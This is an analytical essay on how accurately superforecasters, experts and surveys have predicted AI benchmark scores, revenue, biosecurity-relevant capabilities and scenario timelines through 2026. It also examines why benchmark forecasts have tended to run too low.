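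Despite the warning, superforecasters and experts both underpredicted AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four AI questions. One was about QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on long passages of text. Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025.

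| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The summary doesn't define "probability of the outcome". The most natural reading is the chance of at least as much progress as occurred, meaning a score at least that high or a gold medal at least that early. It can't be the chance of one exact score, because a smooth probability distribution gives almost no probability to any exact number. On this reading, the percentile of the result is 100 minus the number in the table. For the superforecasters, MATH would be at about the 91st percentile and MMLU at about the 93rd.

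If this reading is right, a calibrated group should average about 50%. Both groups were well below that. Yet a 95% alarm threshold would have flagged only the Olympiad medal if it were based on the superforecasters' answers, and nothing if it were based on the experts'. Forecasters who are uncertain enough can repeatedly expect too little progress without triggering an alarm.

The Olympiad question also makes the averages look worse than they should. The benchmark questions were about scores in 2024, so they would have resolved whatever the scores were. But the Olympiad question was about the year of the first gold medal, so if AI had progressed slowly, it would still have been open in mid-2025 and left out of the averages. Without this question, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts.

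Three results are a small sample. If they were independent, a calibrated group would average 12.2% or less, as the superforecasters did, about 0.8% of the time, and 30.0% or less, as the experts did, about 12% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters' forecasts were too low, but the experts could plausibly have been unlucky. Better language models raise scores on all three benchmarks, so the results aren't independent, and the 0.8% and 12% should both be higher.

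According to Steinhardt, the experts' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 95%. By that forecast, the year-end record of 94.8% was almost exactly at the alarm threshold, and the experts gave AI about a 5% chance of doing as well. The institute puts that chance at 21.4%. Perhaps it used a score from earlier in the year, or averaged the experts' individual probabilities while Steinhardt used a combined distribution with thinner tails.

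Forecasters who revised their views after Minerva were often still too cautious. Lifland moved his median date for Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years late.

Superforecasters and experts weren't cautious about all technology. On climate questions, they expected much more progress than occurred:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
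| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so we can't tell from their overall scores which group would provide the better baseline for AI.

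### Two very simple competitors

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The average superforecaster or expert easily beat members of the public but did not beat either rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

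This finding may not apply to AI, because most of the 38 questions were about other things. Many concerned rare events that didn't happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule does very well on those, but on MATH it would have predicted about 50% for 2024. If a trend line were as accurate as a panel of forecasters on AI too, two governments could calculate one for free instead of paying for a panel.

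A straight trend line could be just as bad in the other direction. MATH scores rose by more than 43 points between August 2021 and June 2022, and extending that pace would have put them above 100% before the end of 2023. Someone would have to choose a more sensible curve, which would make the rule less simple and more dependent on judgement.

The XPT's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030, providing more evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

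### Sixty-nine questions and no overall bias

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), an analysis for Open Philanthropy, found no evidence of bias in the tournament's questions taken together, which seems at first to contradict the other two studies. The tournament had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had resolved clearly by June 2023.

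Prieto's test starts with each result's percentile in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. For measures where a lower number meant faster progress, such as a language model's errors in predicting text, he reversed the scale so that a high percentile always meant more progress than expected.

He then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the percentiles are from uniform. Let *S*(*u*) be the share of results at or below percentile *u*, written as a fraction. If the forecasts are calibrated, *S*(*u*) should be close to *u* everywhere. The test finds the largest gap:

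*D* = max |*S*(*u*) − *u*|.

For instance, if only 40% of results fall below the forecast median, the gap there is 10 percentage points. Some gap will appear by chance, so the test compares *D* with a cutoff that chance alone would usually exceed only 5% of the time. With *n* independent results, that cutoff is approximately 1.36/√*n*, or about 16 points for 69 results.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that the forecasts are reliable enough for a notification rule. If 20% of results exceeded the forecasters' 95th percentile, four times as many as should, the gap would be 15 points and the forecasts could still pass. The gap would be the same if 65% of results exceeded the median. The test can detect a large error in the whole distribution, but with so few questions it has little power to detect a problem in the upper tail.

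Pooling all the questions also hid differences between them. Prieto divided them into four categories:

- **Benchmarks:** forecasters expected too little progress.
- **Computing power:** they expected too much, for example in the total capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.
- **Research papers:** they expected too many new papers in various fields of machine learning.
- **Economic indicators:** they expected slightly too much growth in measures such as the market value of technology companies, but this could easily have been chance.

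Errors in opposite directions can cancel out completely. Suppose half the questions are about benchmarks, with results spread evenly between the 50th and 100th percentiles of the forecasts, and half are about papers, with results spread evenly between the 0th and 50th. The combined percentiles are uniform, even though every benchmark forecast was too low and every paper forecast was too high.

Prieto checked whether the difference between categories might be noise. Benchmark results had a significantly higher average percentile than results for computing power or papers. The gap between benchmarks and economic questions was less certain. It was significant in one of his two tests, but the estimates overlapped slightly in the other.

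The benchmark category matters most for a baseline of AI capability. Prieto doubted that some of the other questions measured AI progress at all. Many of the fastest supercomputers run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had none of the graphics chips that AI developers use. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Lifland, who came 15th in the tournament, thought he had erred by ignoring seasonal patterns when he extrapolated paper counts.

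These Metaculus forecasts were at least real forecasts, because Prieto used the last prediction before each question closed, which could be around two years before it resolved. He also found no miss that depended on a paper appearing the day before the deadline, as the MATH result did in 2022.

The forecasts weren't very accurate. About 70% scored better than a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the question's range. The average score was 0.70 (higher is better), compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Apparently, either prize money didn't help much or the questions were unusually hard. Larger crowds didn't do better, but every question had at least 25 forecasters, and adding more may make little difference after that.

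When forecasters expected too much progress, they were often badly wrong. The result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th percentile and their median. A calibrated forecaster would see four times as many results in the higher range as in the lower one. So the distributions were probably too narrow below the median, which is a different fault from misplacing the median itself.

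### How many separate misses were there?

Evidence from before 2022 was mixed. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. A smaller Metaculus tournament from 2019 and 2020, which included leading forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no bias, but only 11 of its numerical questions had resolved. The shared finding of the three later studies is limited to benchmarks, on which AI systems improved faster than people predicted.

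These forecasts provide fewer independent examples than the number of questions suggests. Steinhardt assessed four results in 2022 and two in 2023, and the XPT adds four more. Of those ten, three were on MATH and three on MMLU. Both records in 2023 came from GPT-4. Some people took part in more than one of the forecasting efforts, and at least one XPT participant had read about the earlier misses before answering.

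If every pair of *n* results has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as informative as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent results. For ten results, that is 1.8 independent results with an assumed correlation of 0.5, or 3.6 with an assumed correlation of 0.2. The Metaculus tournament adds other benchmarks, including image recognition tests, so the error probably wasn't confined to a few language tests. But those forecasts also came due during one short period of rapid progress.

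Lifland argued in 2022 that people shouldn't change their views too much because of the MATH and MMLU results, since the July 2021 analysis had leaned toward the opposite conclusion. The XPT results weaken his argument somewhat, although two of the XPT's three benchmarks were the same MATH and MMLU.

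## Have forecasts made since 2023 still been too low?

Since 2023, people have forecast AI scores in coding, hacking, computer use and research mathematics, so the record no longer depends so heavily on MATH and MMLU. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly close on most of these benchmarks, but longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had passed two scores that the median expert expected for 2030, and had solved the kind of mathematical problem that researchers had not expected them to solve until the 2050s.

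### A good year for a crowd of enthusiasts

AI Digest's survey for 2025 drew 421 respondents, mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, almost three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Respondents predicted year-end scores on FrontierMath and four other benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld uses simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document.

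The last column below divides the actual gain by the gain the median forecast implied. A value of 1.0 means the forecast was exactly right, and a higher value means it was too low.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
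| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

On average, scores rose about 15% more than the crowd expected, whereas in the first year of Steinhardt's contest the MATH score rose more than seven times as much as forecasters expected. Four of the five results in 2025 beat the median forecast, but that is weak evidence of bias. Even if the benchmarks were independent, four or more results would beat a calibrated crowd's median about 19% of the time.

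The survey's timing helped the crowd somewhat. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. According to figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement. To be correct, they had to predict a further rise of 16 points, compared with 38 points for those who answered earlier. If AI Digest had closed the survey before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would probably have been lower.

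The combined forecast was the median of the respondents' medians. It has no spread, so nobody can tell at what percentile the 82% on Cybench fell or whether it would have passed a 95% alarm threshold.

Some of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes only from Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks two newer models might have done better. Epoch AI first reported a year-end OSWorld score of 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. If two governments had set an alarm at 70%, the correction would have triggered it after the question seemed settled.

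The same respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old numbers for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have meant about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure may therefore account for two-fifths of the shortfall, and the rest came from underestimating how fast sales would grow.

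Respondents' forecast of public opinion was too high. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the ratings were independent and the forecasts calibrated, that would happen about 12% of the time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category, which is a good reason not to base a baseline on a scale that a developer controls.

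### Scores for 2030 that arrived in 2026

In the summer of 2025, the experts on the LEAP panel forecast the best score on FrontierMath's three lower tiers for three dates. Murphy and colleagues report the median of the experts' answers at each percentile. The final scores come from AI Digest's survey and from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review by a member of the panel.

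| Deadline | Experts' 25th percentile | Experts' median | Experts' 75th percentile | Public's median | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 27% | 40.7% at the deadline |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The first result was high but unremarkable, falling just inside the middle half of the experts' forecast. Nine months later, the best score had passed their 75th percentile for 2030. LEAP did not ask for a 95th percentile, but a smooth curve through the experts' three numbers for 2027 puts 94% at roughly the 98th percentile, with more than a year left. Averaging the experts' probabilities would give a somewhat lower percentile because they disagreed widely. For 2030, for example, 23% of them had a median of at least 90%.

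Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel and expected 97% by 2030. AI came within three points of that about four years before 2030.

However, the experts were forecasting scores on an earlier version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a new version of the whole benchmark, released on 12 June 2026 after Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems. In the three lower tiers, it corrected 123 of the original 300 problems and removed five. If all of those errors had caused graders to reject right answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the old version of those tiers. The true ceiling was probably higher, because an error in a problem does not always make its listed answer wrong. Some of the climb from 40.7% to 94% may still come from the corrections, and an agreement that uses a benchmark as a baseline would have to specify what happens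 when its owner corrects it.

The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro went out of date even faster. The question concerned the benchmark's hardest programming problems, and panelists answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

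This test is tiny, as a reader of the institute's summary pointed out. It had 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five right about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model does so by luck is higher when many take the test. But luck is a poor explanation for a score of 53%, which would be eight problems, because the same model would solve that many less than once in a thousand attempts.

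LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 also looks too low, since a new model almost reached it while the survey was open. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July.

The LEAP panel's forecast of AI use at work was too low, but it may have overestimated how fast use would grow. Todd writes that most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of their work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had shown panelists a starting figure of 2%, and the researchers who produced it later revised their estimates, putting the midpoint for late 2024 at 4.1%. Panelists had therefore expected use to double, while it seems to have grown by about 40%.

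### Individuals who registered numbers for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey. She expected slightly too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, an exception because she answered a week before o3 appeared. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low.

In January 2026 she published medians for the end of that year:

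| Measure | Cotra's median for December 2026 | What had happened by November |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, 50% success | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 174 in November |
| FrontierMath, three lower tiers | About 80% | 94% by September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $100 billion by July for OpenAI and Anthropic alone |

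Cotra gave up on the first number within weeks. The best time horizon had been about five hours in January, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was about 12. Judging from the trend, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she now expected more than 100 hours by December, well above the 40 hours she had given as her 80th percentile. METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely, and its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If nobody can build tasks long enough to measure the best models, a forecast of this kind may never resolve.

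Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly extended the existing trend. The top score in January was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. With seven weeks of the year left, the index had gained 20 points, while Cotra had expected 15 for the full year. The extra five points amount to about four months of progress at the old rate, which is a modest miss compared with those of 2022.

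Cotra also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten tasks by the end of 2026. She gave about an 80% chance to each of the five easier tasks and about 20% to each of the five harder ones. In August she scored the tasks on Planned Obsolescence with help from two AI models. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a passable visual novel (a simple story game). It had not organised a wedding, made a short film fit for a festival or written a first-rate text adventure. The harder mathematics task was to write a paper that a top journal would publish. Cotra thought AI had completed this task in spirit, although critics doubted that AI could explain the work well enough.

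Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may hold up better than that suggests, since they implied that AI would be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August it could do about three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. She also noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

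### Problems that were supposed to last until 2054

Most forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys are too long-range to score yet, but they show how quickly researchers change their minds. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047. The date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

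A revision like this does not prove that the earlier forecast was biased, because ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and reasonable forecasters change their forecasts when they learn something new. If each new survey moved the date closer, that would be stronger evidence of bias, because forecasters who see that pattern should adjust for it.

One forecast from the following survey has already proved wrong. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

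In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, although Todd noted in October that formal validation could take several years. In November, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers and another of the seven Millennium problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several major results from the same ten days. A computer checked the proof, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported that the community behind the proof-checking software Lean then announced its "full confidence" in the result.

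LEAP's experts were closer, but not very close. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years from 2026, that is 4% a year. A quarter gave more than 81%, but even 81% spread the same way gives only about 5% for 2026. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year a lower probability than later ones. On almost any reading, a solution in 2026 was in the early tail of the panel's forecast. Todd had given a 7% chance of one by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

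Few forecasters could say that AI solving a Millennium problem was too obscure to think about. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, many computer scientists named this as the sort of warning that would make them panic.

### Biology: too low on the test, too high in the laboratory

The underprediction that would matter most to a government concerns AI's ability to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of troubleshooting questions about this work. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within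 months of the survey.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the 22.1% average for individual virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities.

This forecast was about five years too late, partly because respondents misjudged the models that already existed. Nobody had yet compared models with teams of virologists, so respondents had to guess how the models would do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team.

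In a second biology study, the forecasts were too high. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

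| | Novices with internet only | Novices with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Those percentages amount to about five people in the first group and four in the second, so the experiment found no sign that AI helped novices finish. With samples this small, it could have missed a modest benefit, but if the forecasters had been right, around 20 people in the AI group would have succeeded. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst.

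The two studies are compatible, because a model can answer hard questions about a failed experiment better than a virologist and still be unable to teach a beginner to keep cells alive in a dish. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the written test and overestimated how much similar models would help people in the lab.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that overestimated AI progress. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. It includes numerical predictions for the steps along the way.

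In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario, scored its 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated how fast each measure had moved as a percentage of the scenario's pace. The overall figure was about 65%, so eight months of real progress cover about five months of the scenario.

The figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging them, but counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July 2026, with more data, their overall estimate had risen to about 75%. Todd, citing a later update from the same group, gives a range of 70% to 90%.

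The scenario's clearest overprediction was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%. AI Digest's respondents also predicted too high a score on this benchmark. OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than in the scenario, but revenue grew faster than even the scenario's bullish team expected. In the scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

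According to Todd, *AI 2027* describes the path its creators considered most likely, and their median dates were later. If people expect some long delays, their median date will be later than their most likely one, so such a scenario should usually predict events too early. A pace of 75% is therefore a smaller error than it appears.

In November 2026 the group concluded that reality was ahead of the scenario in one respect. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which the scenario does not reach until five months later.

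Less than three months earlier, the group had published forecasts from its own model of AI progress. In the most aggressive version, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. So the result would have passed a 95% alarm threshold even with a baseline from some of the most bullish forecasters in the field. But the result is an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold. A speed-up at the lower end of that range would have been much less unexpected.

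Every forecaster in the group now expects AI that outperforms the best human research teams to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Which errors shrank?

Errors in forecasts of benchmark results a year or less ahead have shrunk a great deal since 2022. Cotra's index forecast for 2026 was too low by a factor of about 1.3, measured by the size of the gain, and LEAP's FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of about 1.8. The earlier forecast for MATH missed by a factor of seven.

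For deadlines several years away, the experts' forecasts remain too low, although the evidence somewhat exaggerates the problem. A record score normally only rises, so events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2027 was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the deadline passes. A review written before the deadlines, such as Todd's, will find more underprediction than a review of finished questions. The forecasts for 2030 on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too low regardless of this bias, since AI passed them four or more years early.

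Forecasts of when AI would first do something have had the largest errors, about five years for the virology test and 28 years for a famous mathematics problem. Cotra's forecasts for ten tasks are an exception, perhaps because she looked only one year ahead. Outside benchmarks and mathematics, the errors have no consistent direction. Forecasters underestimated revenue, but overestimated public concern and how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

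Who makes the forecast also matters. AI Digest's respondents answered around the start of 2025 and expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by December. LEAP's experts answered in the summer, with several more months of evidence, and expected 31%. The result was 40.7%. AI Digest's enthusiasts may have come closer partly because their survey listed o3's 24% as the score to beat, while LEAP listed 19%, the best score in Epoch AI's own tests. Within AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

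Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When executives said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question in spring 2026 about AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts. But the superforecasters' caution made them the most accurate group on the laboratory experiment, as it had on hydrogen prices in the XPT. A baseline built from their forecasts would probably flag too many benchmark results as unexpected and too few of AI's practical effects.

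## Why do forecasts of AI benchmarks tend to be too low?

Low forecasts of benchmark scores have several plausible causes, and more than one may affect the same forecast. When forecasts are used as a baseline, the important difference between these causes is how long they last. Forecasters can stop making an arithmetic mistake once someone points it out, but if the problem comes from how people choose benchmarks, it will return with each new benchmark.

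### Percentage points and the S-curve

On most benchmarks, scores follow an S-curve as models improve. They stay near zero at first, climb steeply through the middle and flatten out near 100%. Epoch AI points out that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot where the curve is steep. If a forecaster looks at the flat beginning and expects a few more points a year, the forecast will be much too low once the climb begins.

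Log-odds straighten this curve. For a score *p*, written as a fraction,

log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 10% has −2.2 and 90% has +2.2. Ho and colleagues combine benchmarks using a formula in which the log-odds of a model's score are *α*(*C* − *D*), so a steady rise in capability *C* produces a steady rise in log-odds but not in percentage points.

When Hypermind's forecasters began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, or −2.60 in log-odds. They forecast 12.7%, a rise of about 0.67 in log-odds, but the actual result was 50.3%, a rise of about 2.6. The actual gain was nearly four times the forecast gain when measured in log-odds, compared with more than seven times in percentage points.

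The S-curve doesn't explain the rest of the miss, because the forecasts already roughly followed one. The forecasters expected 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years. The yearly gains grow from 6 to 21 in percentage points, but they are fairly steady in log-odds, at 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88. The forecasters underestimated the pace, expecting log-odds to rise by 2.7 over four years when almost all of that rise happened in the first.

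Some forecasters did go wrong by thinking in percentage points. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. (In log-odds, the three rises are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2.) He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, likewise credits the people who predicted AI capabilities well with "taking log-linear graphs seriously", meaning graphs that show steady proportional growth as a straight line.

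If this were the main cause, forecasts would be too low on benchmarks where models start near zero and too high where they start near the top. AI Digest's respondents did forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, where models started at 72%. Some had argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the curve, but at 72% the steepest part had already passed.

### The number on the page

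Forecasting questions usually show the current record, and people tend to start from a number they are shown and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. One participant in Hypermind's contest suspected that the contest's charts of current scores had lowered the forecasts of people who knew little about AI.

AI Digest's survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, so it collected FrontierMath forecasts both before and after OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, while the median afterwards was around 10% too high. The Epoch analyst who reported this had also forecast too high, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by December.

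The test is imperfect because o3 was also good evidence about future progress, and different people answered before and after it. But it suggests that anchoring pulls forecasts towards the latest score, whether that raises or lowers them. Forecasts would then be too low when the displayed score is out of date, and could be too high just after a large jump.

### Expecting little to change

Forecasters do well in geopolitics by expecting little change, because most of the wars and coups they are asked about don't happen within the year. The same habit may have made the superforecasters in the XPT less accurate on AI, where they expected less progress than the experts did. AI Digest's respondents similarly underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, more than on any other benchmark in the survey. Based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, Epoch AI thinks many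 pointed to how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend.

However, the same superforecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they don't assume that every technology will stay as it is. Machine learning researchers, who rarely forecast elections, were also far too cautious about famous mathematics problems. The habit may therefore explain why superforecasters' forecasts were lower than experts', but it can't explain why both were too low. If it does explain the gap, the gap should persist on new AI questions until superforecasters have more experience with AI.

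### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecast's range can be too narrow without its median being too low. If the narrow range were the only fault, as many results would fall below the 5th percentile as above the 95th. But when the median is also too low, a narrow range can put a result that is only moderately above the median beyond the 95th percentile.

The S-curve makes it easy for forecasters to cut the upper tail short. Suppose a forecaster's median for MATH is 12.7%, and they think they could be wrong by 1.5 in log-odds either way. Their range should run from 3% to 39%, which extends almost three times as far above the median as below it. A symmetrical bell curve in percentage points would leave out much of the upper range, which is what matters because the record score can't fall.

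In 2025, the ranges for benchmarks were about right. AI Digest let respondents add 80% intervals, and Epoch AI reports how many contained the result:

| Question | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue of AI companies | 57.7% |

The five benchmarks average 81%. Only about 40% of the people who forecast each benchmark gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. Five results are also a very small sample, however many people predicted them. Still, narrow ranges seem to have been a bigger problem for revenue than for benchmarks that year.

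### Old forecasts and unreleased models

AI companies have models that outsiders can't test. According to the website Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic showed a higher trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

Secrecy alone doesn't make forecasts too low, though. If companies always release a model four months after finishing it, January's public record shows what they had in September, and December's shows what they had in August. The delay is the same at both ends of the forecast, so someone who extends a steady public trend will be right on average. Their forecast will be too low if the delay shrinks or if the hidden models are improving faster than earlier ones did. Forecasters can also misjudge what companies will publish. Many respondents thought developers would be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench for fear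 of drawing scrutiny.

An old forecast is likewise less accurate but not necessarily lower, unless the forecasters mistook an outdated figure for the current one, as they did with AI Digest's revenue question. If age were a major cause of error, forecasts would be less accurate the longer before resolution they were made. Prieto found no such pattern in the Metaculus tournament, where forecasts were made from less than a year to about two years before resolution. His test covered all kinds of questions and measured accuracy, not whether forecasts were too high or too low.

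### Benchmarks chosen because models fail them

Researchers have little reason to publish a test that current models already pass. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that benchmarks on which the top models score poorly also attract more attention. A low score can mean that the problems are very hard, or that nobody has tried them properly yet. Benchmarks chosen for their low scores will include some of each kind, and scores on the second kind can rise very quickly. On LAMBADA, a 2016 test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

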